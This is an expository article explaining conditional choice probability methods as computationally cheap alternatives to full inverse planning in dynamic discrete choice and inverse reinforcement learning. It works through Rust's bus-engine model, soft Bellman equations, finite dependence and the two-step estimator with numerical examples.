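# Conditional choice probability methods as cheap alternatives to full inverse planning

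## What is inverse planning, and why is it expensive?

Inverse planning means inferring what a person wants from what they do. The analyst assumes that the person plans by weighing present payoffs against future ones, and looks for payoffs that would make the observed behaviour sensible. The standard procedure is to guess the payoffs, solve the resulting planning problem, compare the solution with the behaviour, and guess again. Conditional choice probability methods, which the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced in 1993, skip most of that planning. They estimate how often people take each action in each situation and use those frequencies to estimate the value of future payoffs. The amount of computation this saves depends on how long the planning problem takes to solve.

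Economists, engineers and psychologists all do inverse planning, under different names. Economists call it dynamic discrete choice and use it mainly to predict how people would respond to an untried government policy. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data contain almost no variation in the tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under lower taxes.

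Inverse planning is known in robotics and machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning, after a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. An engineer who cannot write down what counts as a well-cleaned table can use it to infer the criteria from demonstrations. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences.

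The phrase "inverse planning" comes from cognitive science. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled the concept on the idea that vision is inverse graphics, and proposed that people do something similar whenever they guess each other's goals. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. The model that best matched the ratings used Bayes' rule to invert a planner and allowed the goal to change along the way.

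### The planning problem

A planning problem usually takes the form of a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, an immediate reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor is the weight on a reward one period later, so at $\beta = 0.99$ a reward a hundred periods away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward today.

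The standard example is from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month for each bus whether to keep the engine or put in a rebuilt one. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine moves the bus up by zero, one or two bins, and replacing it resets the mileage to zero. The reward is minus the month's operating cost, which rises with mileage, or minus the cost of a replacement engine.

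A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it brings in from a given state onwards. The highest attainable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The term in brackets is the value of taking action $a$ now and planning well afterwards. $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, which is why solving it takes so much computation. Working out whether to replace a bus engine this month requires also working out the value of every mileage the bus might reach later.

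In the inverse problem, the analyst has a record of states and actions and tries to infer the reward. The analyst estimates the transitions from the record and usually assumes a discount factor. Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so the analyst also needs some assumption to choose among them. Rust used the word "inverse" for this problem in a footnote, thirteen years before Ng and Russell.

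### Where the randomness comes from

The Bellman equation nearly always gives one best action per state, so a planner who followed it would replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced his at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, which the plain model cannot explain with any reward. Rust objected to the usual statistical fix, which is to add a random error to the predicted choice. He considered it inconsistent because the same person would be optimising in the theory and departing from the optimum at random in the statistics.

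Rust instead assumed that Zurcher saw things missing from the data. Every month each action carries an extra payoff $\varepsilon(a)$, called a shock, which Zurcher knows and the analyst does not. A failed component might lower the payoff to "keep", and a workshop with no free bay might lower the payoff to "replace". Rust also assumed that this month's shock does not directly affect next month's mileage or shock, which he admitted was a strong restriction. It simplifies the problem because Zurcher's expectations about the future then depend only on the visible state and the action.

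The last assumption concerns the shape of the shocks. They are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x+\gamma)})$, with $\gamma \approx 0.577$ to make the average zero. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of an action before its shock:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of arriving in $s'$, averaged over the shocks that will occur there. The person takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. Since the shocks are independent, the chance that this largest total falls below $x$ is a product over actions:

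$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x+\gamma-Q(s,a))}\big) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-(x+\gamma)} \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Its average is therefore exactly that shift, so $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Substituting into the definition of $Q$ gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$$

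The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp, which exceeds that maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Its solution is the soft Q, which economists call the choice-specific value.

The choice probabilities follow from a similar calculation. For action $a$ to win with a total of $x$, its own total must equal $x$ and every other total must lie below. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second and integrating over $x$ leaves the softmax rule, or multinomial logit:

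$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

To an outside observer, $\pi(a|s)$ is the conditional choice probability (CCP), the chance that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. With two actions, the person takes the better one 73 per cent of the time if its $Q$ is higher by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is higher by 3. These differences are in units of the shocks' scale $\sigma$, so for larger shocks one divides every $Q$ by $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the person becomes the deterministic planner again.

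We can derive the same formulas without shocks if the person chooses the probabilities directly and the reward includes a bonus equal to the entropy of those probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. In each state the person then maximises $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,[Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)]$. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, makes $\pi(a|s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the maximum is $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the equivalence in full. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning starts from the entropy version.

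The two readings use the same mathematics but make different psychological assumptions. Under the first, Zurcher always does the best thing given what he knows, and his choices look random only because the analyst doesn't know all his reasons. Under the second, he randomises on purpose. Kang points out that we can't tell the two apart from any record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust doubt that people randomise deliberately, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a partial defence by Matejka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of gathering information before a choice, but that argument covers only a single choice, not a sequence. Baker and colleagues instead use the softmax to model noise in how people carry out their plans. These differences matter when judging what would be good for the person, because an unusual choice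 had a good hidden reason on Rust's reading but may have been a slip on Baker's.

### The nested fixed point algorithm

Suppose the reward depends on a few unknown numbers $\theta$. For Zurcher these could be the cost of a replacement and the rate at which operating costs climb with mileage. The likelihood is the probability, under a given $\theta$, of the whole record of states and choices:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_i \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_{it}|s_{it})\; p(s_{it}|s_{i,t-1},a_{i,t-1})$$

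with $i$ running over people (or buses) and $t$ over periods. The second factor does not involve the reward. The analyst can estimate the transitions separately, in the simplest case by counting how often each follows each state and action, and then look for the $\theta$ that maximises the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a_{it}|s_{it})$ over all observed choices.

There is no formula for $\pi_\theta$ in terms of $\theta$. Between them stands the soft Q, and the only way to get it is to solve the soft Bellman equation. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm therefore puts one computation inside another:

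1. Choose a trial $\theta$.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for $Q_\theta$.
3. Turn $Q_\theta$ into choice probabilities by the softmax rule and compute the likelihood of the data.
4. Move $\theta$ in a direction that raises the likelihood, and go back to step 2 until no move helps.

Full inverse planning means any procedure that solves the whole planning problem again for every candidate reward. It computes the maximum likelihood estimate, which under standard conditions has the smallest attainable variance in large samples. But the search eventually discards every reward it solves for except the last.

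When there are only a few candidate goals, as with the three marked goals in the mazes of Baker and colleagues, one can plan for each in turn. When the reward has continuous parameters, the candidates can't all be listed. On an IBM PC, Rust needed about 60 seconds to solve his 90-state problem once, and about four minutes for a complete evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives on some 16,000 monthly observations. At that rate, 200 evaluations take more than thirteen hours. Rust also compared eight forms of the operating-cost function on three samples of buses, and most of those combinations needed a separate search. In this small problem, though, planning took only a quarter of the time, and processing the data took the rest.

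### Counting the operations

The simplest way to solve the soft Bellman equation is value iteration, which starts with any guess for $Q$, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. The method works because each sweep brings any two guesses closer together. If they differ by at most $\Delta$ anywhere, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most $\Delta$, and discounting shrinks the gap to $\beta\Delta$. After $k$ sweeps the error is at most $\beta^k$ times what it was at the start. With $\beta = 0.99$, cutting the error a millionfold takes $\ln(10^6)/(-\ln 0.99)$ sweeps, or about 1,375.

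In each sweep, the computer averages over next states for every state and action. If the transitions are dense, meaning that any state can lead to any other, this takes $|A||S|^2$ multiplications, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, a sweep takes 5 million multiplications and a full solution takes about 7 billion. Solving the problem for each of 200 trial rewards takes about 1.4 trillion.

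The number of trials varies a good deal with the quality of the outer search. Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, ran the nested algorithm on simulated bus data as a benchmark for their own method, which searches over rewards and values together and imposes the Bellman equation as a constraint. The nested algorithm took about 189 likelihood evaluations per run at a discount factor of 0.975, according to the original table as Iskhakov and colleagues reprint it in their slides. Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015), in a comment under the same title, needed about 14 because they made better use of derivatives. So 200 is a fair figure for a plain search over a handful of parameters, but high for a well-built one.

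Policy iteration solves the same equation in far fewer steps. It starts from a policy, finds that policy's exact value by solving a system of linear equations, one per state, uses that value to derive a better policy, and repeats. Each step takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations. Iskhakov and colleagues combined the two methods, using value iteration to get near the solution and policy iteration to finish. They needed about 12 sweeps of value iteration and 4 policy steps per solution, almost regardless of the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.995, the combined method averaged about 145 sweeps and 55 policy steps per estimation, while Su and Judd's benchmark, which used value iteration alone, averaged nearly 750,000 sweeps.

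The table gives rough operation counts for a single solution with 5 actions and dense transitions. The counts assume that policy iteration takes four steps, each at the full cubic rate, and that value iteration runs until the error falls by a factor of a million.

| States | Discount factor | Sweeps of value iteration | Operations, value iteration | Operations, policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
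| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1,375 | 7 billion | 4 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 138,000 | 690 billion | 4 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 1,375 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

Policy iteration is by far the faster method when the person is very patient, as in Rust's model, where the monthly discount factor was 0.9999, but by far the slower one when there are many states.

There are usually many states, because each combination of levels of the variables that matter to the decision is a separate state. With $d$ variables at $N$ levels each, there are $N^d$ states. Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. If Zurcher had considered six variables for each bus, with ten levels each, the model would have a million states. At ten billion operations a second, 200 solutions by value iteration take a little over two minutes with 1,000 states and more than four years with a million. The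 table of transition probabilities for a million states would alone fill about 40 terabytes.

Real problems often take less computation than that, because their transitions are sparse. Zurcher's buses could reach only three mileage bins in a month, and Rust used this pattern to cut his solution time by at least half. For problems with continuous variables, however, Rawat and Rust cite a theorem of Chow and Tsitsiklis that the worst-case effort of any algorithm grows at least as fast as $1/((1-\beta)\epsilon)$ raised to the power $2d_s + d_c$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $d_s$ and $d_c$ are the numbers of continuous state and choice variables. With three continuous state variables and one continuous choice variable, halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by 128. The bound may not apply to problems with only a few possible actions. Most of the computation in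 those problems goes into averaging over next states, and economists still disagree about how much random sampling can reduce it.

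## How can observed choices replace planning?

The nested fixed point algorithm computes the value of the person's future under every candidate reward. The person has already done this calculation for the true reward and acted on the result. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) showed that an analyst can recover much of that result from how often the person makes each choice. For example, if someone hardly ever replaces a machine in good condition, keeping it must be worth much more to them than replacing it, and under the softmax rule the frequency also determines how much more.

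### From frequencies to values

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives $\log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$. The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it drops out when we subtract one action from another:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Suppose the owner of a machine replaces it in 10 per cent of periods when it is good and in 40 per cent when it is worn. The gap between the soft Q of keeping and that of replacing is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197$ for a good machine and $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ for a worn one. Both gaps include everything the owner expects to happen later, but the analyst can calculate them from the replacement rates without computing those expectations.

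The log-sum-exp in the first equation is $V(s)$, so rearranging gives the identity on which the rest of the method depends:

$$V(s) = Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s) \quad \text{for any action } a$$

This relation holds for actions the person rarely takes as well as common ones, so the analyst can replace any unknown $V$ with the value of one convenient action plus a number computed from the data.

The term $-\log \pi(a|s)$ is also the average shock of action $a$ in the periods when the person chooses it. The probability density for action $a$ to win with a total of $x$ works out as $\pi(a|s)$ times the density of the largest total. The winning total therefore has the same distribution, with mean $V(s)$, whichever action wins. When $a$ wins, that total is $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, so

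$$E[\varepsilon(a) \mid s, a \text{ chosen}] = V(s) - Q(s,a) = -\log \pi(a|s)$$

The shock to replacing a good machine averages 2.303 when the owner replaces it, while the shock to keeping it averages 0.105 when the owner keeps it. Replacing a good machine is usually a poor idea, so the owner does it only when something outside the data makes it unusually attractive. Averaged over both actions, the shock to the chosen action equals the entropy of the policy, which is why the entropy version of the model leads to the same formulas. Hotz and Miller's expression has an extra 0.577 because their shocks do not average zero. For shocks of scale $\sigma$, one multiplies the logarithms by $\sigma$.

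In *Nonstationary dynamic models with finite dependence*, Arcidiacono and Miller (2019) interpret the same quantity as the expected loss from committing to action $a$ before seeing the shocks instead of choosing after seeing them. An owner who commits to keeping a good machine loses little, because they would nearly always have kept it anyway.

### Shocks of other shapes

The logarithm is special to Gumbel shocks, but the inversion works for many other distributions. Hotz and Miller's theorem needs each shock to add to the reward of its action, and the shocks to have a known joint distribution with a density. It also needs the shocks to be independent over time given the state, as Rust assumed:

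$$p(s',\varepsilon'|s,\varepsilon,a) = g(\varepsilon'|s')\,p(s'|s,a)$$

where $g$ is the density of the shocks. Under these conditions, the CCPs in a state determine all the differences in $Q$ between the actions there.

Hotz and Miller prove this from the derivatives of the choice probabilities, but there is a shorter argument for shocks that can take any value. Suppose two sets of values differ by more than a constant but give the same choice probabilities in some state. Adding a constant to every value changes no choice, so we can shift the second set until no action is worth more than in the first set and at least one is worth the same. Moving from the first set to the second then lowers the values of some actions and leaves the others unchanged. Wherever the shocks led to an unchanged action being chosen, that action is still chosen, and for some other shocks an unchanged action replaces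 a lowered one. The total probability of choosing an unchanged action is therefore higher under the second set, which contradicts the assumption that the probabilities are the same.

Once the differences in $Q$ are known, so is the average shock of each chosen action. It follows that $V(s) - Q(s,a)$ is always some function of the CCPs in state $s$, and only its form depends on the shocks. Suppose the owner can replace the machine with a new one or a reconditioned one, and a busy workshop makes both less attractive at once. The nested logit model allows for this by letting the shocks within a group of actions be correlated. For an action in such a group, Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in the *Supplement* to a paper on hidden differences between people, derive a formula that becomes, for shocks with mean zero,

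$$V(s) - Q(s,a) = -\lambda \log \pi(a|s) - (1-\lambda)\log \sum_{a' \in \text{group}} \pi(a'|s)$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the correlation is stronger. At $\lambda = 1$ the Gumbel formula returns. Normally distributed shocks have no such closed form, as Ransom, in *Estimating Dynamic Models Without Solving Value Functions*, points out, and the analyst has to simulate. For general distributions, Hao and Kasahara (2024), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, recommend a numerical method by Chiong and colleagues that treats the inversion as a mass-transport problem.

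The analyst has to assume the distribution, and the same 10 per cent implies a different gap in value under a different assumption. Independence over time is probably the harder condition to meet. Hotz and Miller give the example of a worker's private belief about how well a job suits them, which persists over time and affects each decision to stay. Frequencies that leave out this belief are not the probabilities the theorem requires. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) extends the method to hidden traits that stay fixed or follow a Markov chain.

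### The machine worked through

To get from values to rewards, the analyst also needs to know how the machine's condition changes. Suppose that if the owner keeps a good machine, it has a 0.5 probability of being worn next period. A worn machine stays worn until the owner replaces it, and replacing either kind gives a good machine next period. The discount factor is 0.9. Keeping a good machine costs nothing, keeping a worn one costs $c$, and replacing either costs $R$. We want to find $R$ and $c$ from the replacement rates of 0.1 and 0.4, which we treat as exact for now.

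Begin with the value of replacing. The cost and the next state are the same whatever the machine's condition, so

$$Q(\text{good},\text{replace}) = Q(\text{worn},\text{replace}) = -R + 0.9\,V(\text{good})$$

Applying the identity to "replace" in each state and subtracting removes this common value:

$$V(\text{worn}) - V(\text{good}) = \log 0.1 - \log 0.4 = \log(0.1/0.4) = -1.386$$

So a worn machine is worth 1.386 less than a good one, and this number came straight from two observed frequencies.

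For a good machine, keeping gives no immediate reward and leads to a worn machine half the time. The soft Q of keeping is therefore $0.9\,V(\text{good}) + 0.45 \times (-1.386)$, or $0.9\,V(\text{good}) - 0.624$. The gap between keeping and replacing is then $R - 0.624$. From the frequencies, that gap is 2.197, so $R = 2.821$.

Keeping a worn machine has a soft Q of $-c + 0.9\,V(\text{worn})$. The gap between keeping and replacing is $-c + R + 0.9 \times (-1.386)$, which must equal 0.405. With $R = 2.821$, this gives $c = 1.168$.

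To check the answer against the soft Bellman equation, we need the levels of the values as well as their differences. The identity for replacing a good machine is $V(\text{good}) = -2.821 + 0.9\,V(\text{good}) + 2.303$, so $V(\text{good}) = -5.185$ and $V(\text{worn}) = -6.571$. In the table, we put these into the definition of the soft Q and then recompute the values and the replacement rates.

| State | Soft Q of keeping | Soft Q of replacing | Log-sum-exp of the two | Replacement rate from softmax |
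|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −5.290 | −7.487 | −5.185 | 0.10 |
| Worn | −7.082 | −7.487 | −6.571 | 0.40 |

The log-sum-exps match the values we started from, so the soft Bellman equation holds, and the softmax rule returns the observed rates. Full inverse planning would find the same $R$ and $c$ by search, using up to 84 sweeps of value iteration for each candidate pair to bring the values within 0.001 of the solution.

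An analyst who ignored the future would treat the gaps of $2.197$ and $0.405$ as differences in immediate reward and conclude that $R = 2.197$ and $c = 1.792$. This overstates how unpleasant it is to run a worn machine, because the owner replaces it partly to have a good machine in later periods. The term containing $-1.386$ accounts for that motive.

### Actions that end or reset the process

The calculation was short because replacing the machine resets its condition. Suppose the owner of a worn machine commits to one of two plans: keep it now and replace it next period, or replace it now and again next period. Both plans lead to a good machine two periods from now, so everything after that is worth the same and cancels when we compare them. Replacing a good machine next period is usually not sensible, but neither plan has to be, because the $-\log\pi$ terms make up for the value lost by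 committing to next period's choice.

Economists call an action of this kind a renewal action. Whatever the person does today, a renewal action tomorrow leads to the same distribution of states the day after. Replacing a bus engine is the standard example, and Arcidiacono and Miller also mention changing jobs, which discards whatever the worker had learned about the old one. If the renewal action costs $R$ in every state, as an engine does in Rust's model, the general formula is

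$$Q(s,\text{keep}) - Q(s,\text{replace}) = r(s,\text{keep}) + R + \beta \sum_{s'} \big[p(s'|s,\text{replace}) - p(s'|s,\text{keep})\big] \log \pi(\text{replace}|s')$$

The left side is the log-ratio of today's CCPs. The right side depends on the future only through the probability of replacement next month. A bus can reach three mileage bins in a month if the engine is kept and three if it is replaced, so the formula uses at most six of these probabilities. Full inverse planning would solve for the value of all 90 bins.

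Hotz and Miller's own example uses a terminal action, one that ends the decision problem. A couple decides each period whether to be sterilised, which they cannot undo. Until then, a child arrives each period with a fixed probability, and the couple's reward depends on how many children they have. After sterilisation the family size never changes, so the value of sterilising is the same payoff in every remaining period, discounted and added up. The value of waiting follows from applying the identity to sterilisation one period ahead:

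$$Q(s,\text{wait}) = r(s,\text{wait}) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,\text{wait})\big[Q(s',\text{sterilise}) - \log \pi(\text{sterilise}|s')\big]$$

The sum has only two terms, one for a birth and one for no birth. The couple may face decades of further decisions, but the analyst needs only two sterilisation rates to capture everything those decisions add to the value of waiting. The same method works for a firm that leaves an industry for good. Hotz and Miller note that the action need not be terminal, so long as the analyst can easily obtain its value in some other way.

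### Finite dependence

In many problems no single action ends or resets anything, but values can still cancel after a few periods. Arcidiacono and Miller's 2011 paper developed this wider class of problems, and their 2019 paper gives the more general definition. It uses the fact that the identity holds for every action, and so for any weighted average of actions:

$$V(s) = \sum_a w(a)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)\big] \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_a w(a) = 1$$

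Two actions available in the same state have $\rho$-period finite dependence if the analyst can choose weights on actions over the next $\rho$ periods so that both starting actions lead to the same distribution of states $\rho + 1$ periods from now. The difference in their soft Q then involves only rewards and CCPs from those few periods. Terminal and renewal actions are the case $\rho = 1$, with all the weight next period on the terminal or renewal action. Because finite dependence is defined for a pair of actions in a given state, it may hold in some parts of a model and fail in others.

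The weights must add up to one, but they can be negative or larger than one. Arcidiacono and Miller show why this is useful with a model of job search. Each period a person either stays at home or applies for temporary work, and an application succeeds with a probability that changes over time. Every period of work adds one unit of experience. Suppose the chance of success is 0.6 now and 0.4 next period. Someone who applies now and then stays at home gains a unit of experience with probability 0.6. Someone who stays at home now can raise that probability to at most 0.4 by applying next period. But a weight of 1.5 on applying next period and −0.5 on staying at home gives $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. Nobody could follow such a plan, but the algebra is valid and the later values cancel.

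Before 2019, researchers guessed such weights and then checked them. Arcidiacono and Miller replaced this with a procedure that determines in a finite number of steps whether suitable weights exist. For one-period dependence, the procedure checks whether a system of linear equations has a solution. The size of the system depends on how many states the person can reach within two periods, which may be far fewer than the model contains. Over longer horizons, the equations are nonlinear because weights from different periods are multiplied together.

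Hao and Kasahara let the weights depend on the current state as well as the next one. They argue that two-period dependence then holds in a wide range of models with random transitions, including some that economists had thought lacked the property. Their evidence is partly numerical, with the terms that should cancel coming out close to zero in their computations. Lining up the states is harder in games because the other players react to what a player did last period, so a firm that resets its own position does not also reset its rivals' positions.

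Finite dependence also lets the analyst assume less. A full model of schooling decisions needs a retirement age and a reward function for older workers, even if the data cover people only into their twenties or thirties. If the later values cancel after two or three periods, the analyst doesn't have to model the decades after the data end.

### When nothing cancels

Without finite dependence, the analyst has to follow the future all the way. The CCPs still make this easier than planning. Using the CCPs themselves as the weights, and writing out $Q$, gives

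$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The unknown values enter linearly here because the policy is already available from the data, whereas in the soft Bellman equation they are inside a log-sum-exp. This gives one linear equation per state, the same system that policy iteration solves at each step. The matrix to be inverted depends on the CCPs and the transitions but not on the reward, so it only needs to be inverted once for all candidate rewards.

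If transitions are dense and a computer performs ten billion operations a second, that inversion still takes about a tenth of a second for 1,000 states and about three years for a million. Estimating the policy from the data avoids repeated planning, but it doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality.

If the analyst already knows the reward of one action $a^*$ in every state, there is no need to search over rewards at all. Applying the identity to that action gives

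$$V(s) = r(s,a^*) - \log \pi(a^*|s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a^*)\,V(s')$$

which is again one linear equation per state, now with nothing unknown except $V$. From $V$ the analyst gets every soft Q as $V(s) + \log \pi(a|s)$, and then every remaining reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. Such an action is an anchor action. The machine example relied on different restrictions, a reward of zero for keeping a good machine and an equal replacement cost in both states, because two frequencies can't determine four separate rewards.

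For large state spaces, Hotz, Miller, Sanders and Smith proposed in 1994 to replace the linear system with simulation, and the lecture notes *Hotz-Miller approach* set out the steps for Rust's buses. To value an action in some state, the analyst draws the next state from the estimated transitions and the next action from the observed CCPs, and repeats this for many periods. The analyst adds up the discounted rewards and, from the second period onwards, the expected shocks $-\log \pi$, then averages the totals over many such paths to approximate the soft Q. This avoids the large matrix and involves only the states that the paths visit, but it adds sampling noise, and the paths have to be long when the person is patient. If they are cut off once discounting shrinks a reward to less than a thousandth of its original value, they last 66 periods at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 69,000 at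 the 0.9999 that Rust used.

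## How does the two-step estimator work?

In the machine example, two exact replacement rates determined two unknown costs. With real data, the rates are only estimates, often for hundreds of states, and the reward usually has just a few parameters, so no parameters will fit every rate exactly. In the two-step estimator, the analyst first estimates the CCPs and the transitions from the record, then holds those estimates fixed and searches for the reward parameters that fit best.

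### Estimating the policy

The simplest way to estimate a CCP is to count. Suppose the record covers 1,700 periods. The machine was good in 800 of them, and the owner replaced it in 80 of those. It was worn in the other 900, and the owner replaced it in 360. The estimates $\hat\pi(\text{replace}|s)$ are then $80/800 = 0.1$ and $360/900 = 0.4$. Counting also gives the transition probabilities. If the owner kept a good machine in 720 periods and it was worn a period later in 360 of those cases, the estimated probability of wear is 0.5.

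Counting works badly when there are many states, because most of them appear in the record only a few times or never. An action that nobody took in some state gets an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm. Hotz and Miller therefore also allow for smoothing, which borrows observations from similar states:

$$\hat\pi(a|s) = \frac{\sum_t k\big((s_t - s)/h\big)\,1\{a_t = a\}}{\sum_t k\big((s_t - s)/h\big)}$$

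Here $1\{a_t = a\}$ equals 1 if the person took action $a$ in period $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $k$ is largest for observations in state $s$ and falls with distance from $s$. The bandwidth $h$ controls how fast it falls. A wide bandwidth reduces noise but blurs real differences between states.

### Valuing the observed policy

The second step begins by combining the CCPs and transitions into a single matrix with entries $F(s,s') = \sum_a \hat\pi(a|s)\,\hat p(s'|s,a)$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the person behaves as observed. A good machine is good again next period if the owner replaces it (0.1) or keeps it and it doesn't wear (0.45), so the first entry is 0.55. With $\bar r_\theta(s)$ for the average reward under the estimated CCPs and $\bar\varepsilon(s) = -\sum_a \hat\pi(a|s)\log\hat\pi(a|s)$ for the average shock to the chosen action, the linear equations for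 $V$ from the previous section have the solution

$$V = (I - \beta F)^{-1}(\bar r_\theta + \bar\varepsilon)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the machine, with good first and worn second,

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.40 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9F)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.32 & 4.68 \\ 4.16 & 5.84 \end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse equals $I + \beta F + \beta^2F^2 + \dots$, so its entries are expected discounted numbers of periods. Someone who starts with a good machine can expect to spend 5.32 discounted periods with a good one and 4.68 with a worn one. Each row adds up to 10, which is $1/(1-\beta)$.

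This $V$ is the value, under a trial reward, of continuing to behave as observed. If the trial replacement cost is 10, full inverse planning computes how rarely the owner would replace the machine. The two-step estimator still uses the observed replacement rates of 10 and 40 per cent, which are far too high for an owner facing that cost. The shortcut is harmless at the true reward, where the observed policy is optimal and both methods therefore give the same values.

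The computation becomes especially simple if the reward is linear in its parameters, $r_\theta(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^K \theta_k\,\phi_k(s,a)$, where the features $\phi_k$ are known functions. The machine has two features. One is −1 when the owner replaces the machine and 0 otherwise, and its parameter is $R$. The other is −1 when the owner keeps a worn machine, and its parameter is $c$. Writing $\bar\phi_k(s)$ for the average of a feature under the estimated CCPs, the value splits into

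$$V(s) = \sum_{k=1}^K \theta_k W_k(s) + W_0(s), \qquad W_k = (I-\beta F)^{-1}\bar\phi_k, \qquad W_0 = (I-\beta F)^{-1}\bar\varepsilon$$

Each $W$ solves a linear system with one equation per state. There are $K+1$ systems, $K$ for the features and one for the shocks, and they all share the same matrix. None of them involves $\theta$, so the analyst solves them once, before the search begins.

### A logit regression with discounted features

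Adding the present period to the discounted future gives the soft Q of each action:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \sum_k \theta_k z_k(s,a) + z_0(s,a)$$

with $z_k(s,a) = \phi_k(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)W_k(s')$ and $z_0(s,a) = \beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)W_0(s')$. The $z_k$ are discounted features: how much of feature $k$ the person can expect from now on after taking action $a$. The table gives them for the machine, with the minus signs left off.

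| Action | Discounted replacements | Discounted periods of running a worn machine | Discounted future shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a good machine | 2.320 | 2.840 | 4.573 |
| Keep a worn machine | 2.476 | 4.153 | 4.754 |
| Replace either | 3.164 | 2.528 | 4.392 |

Replacing now raises the expected number of replacements by less than one, because an owner with a new machine is less likely to replace it soon. Subtracting rows gives the log-odds of keeping over replacing, which are $0.844R - 0.312c + 0.181$ for a good machine and $0.688R - 1.624c + 0.362$ for a worn one. Setting these equal to the observed log-odds, 2.197 and 0.405, gives $R = 2.821$ and $c = 1.168$, as before.

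With more states than parameters, the analyst instead maximises

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[ Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \log\sum_a e^{Q_\theta(s_t,a)} \Big]$$

This is the log-likelihood of a multinomial logit regression with the discounted features as regressors and $z_0$ as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at one. Economists call it a pseudo-likelihood because the values in it come from estimated CCPs rather than from solving the planning problem.

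The function $\ell$ is concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Its first term is linear in $\theta$, and its second subtracts a log-sum-exp of linear functions, which is convex. The matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ is minus the covariance matrix of the discounted features across actions, under the predicted probabilities, summed over the observations. The maximum is unique unless some nonzero linear combination of the discounted features has the same value for every action in each observed state. For example, a fixed payoff of 1 in every period adds 10 to every soft Q at a discount factor of 0.9. This doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the payoff's coefficient can't be estimated from any amount of data.

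The likelihood in full inverse planning has no such guarantee, because its $Q_\theta$ solves the soft Bellman equation and is a curved function of $\theta$. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2010), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, advise searching from several starting points to check that the peak found is the highest.

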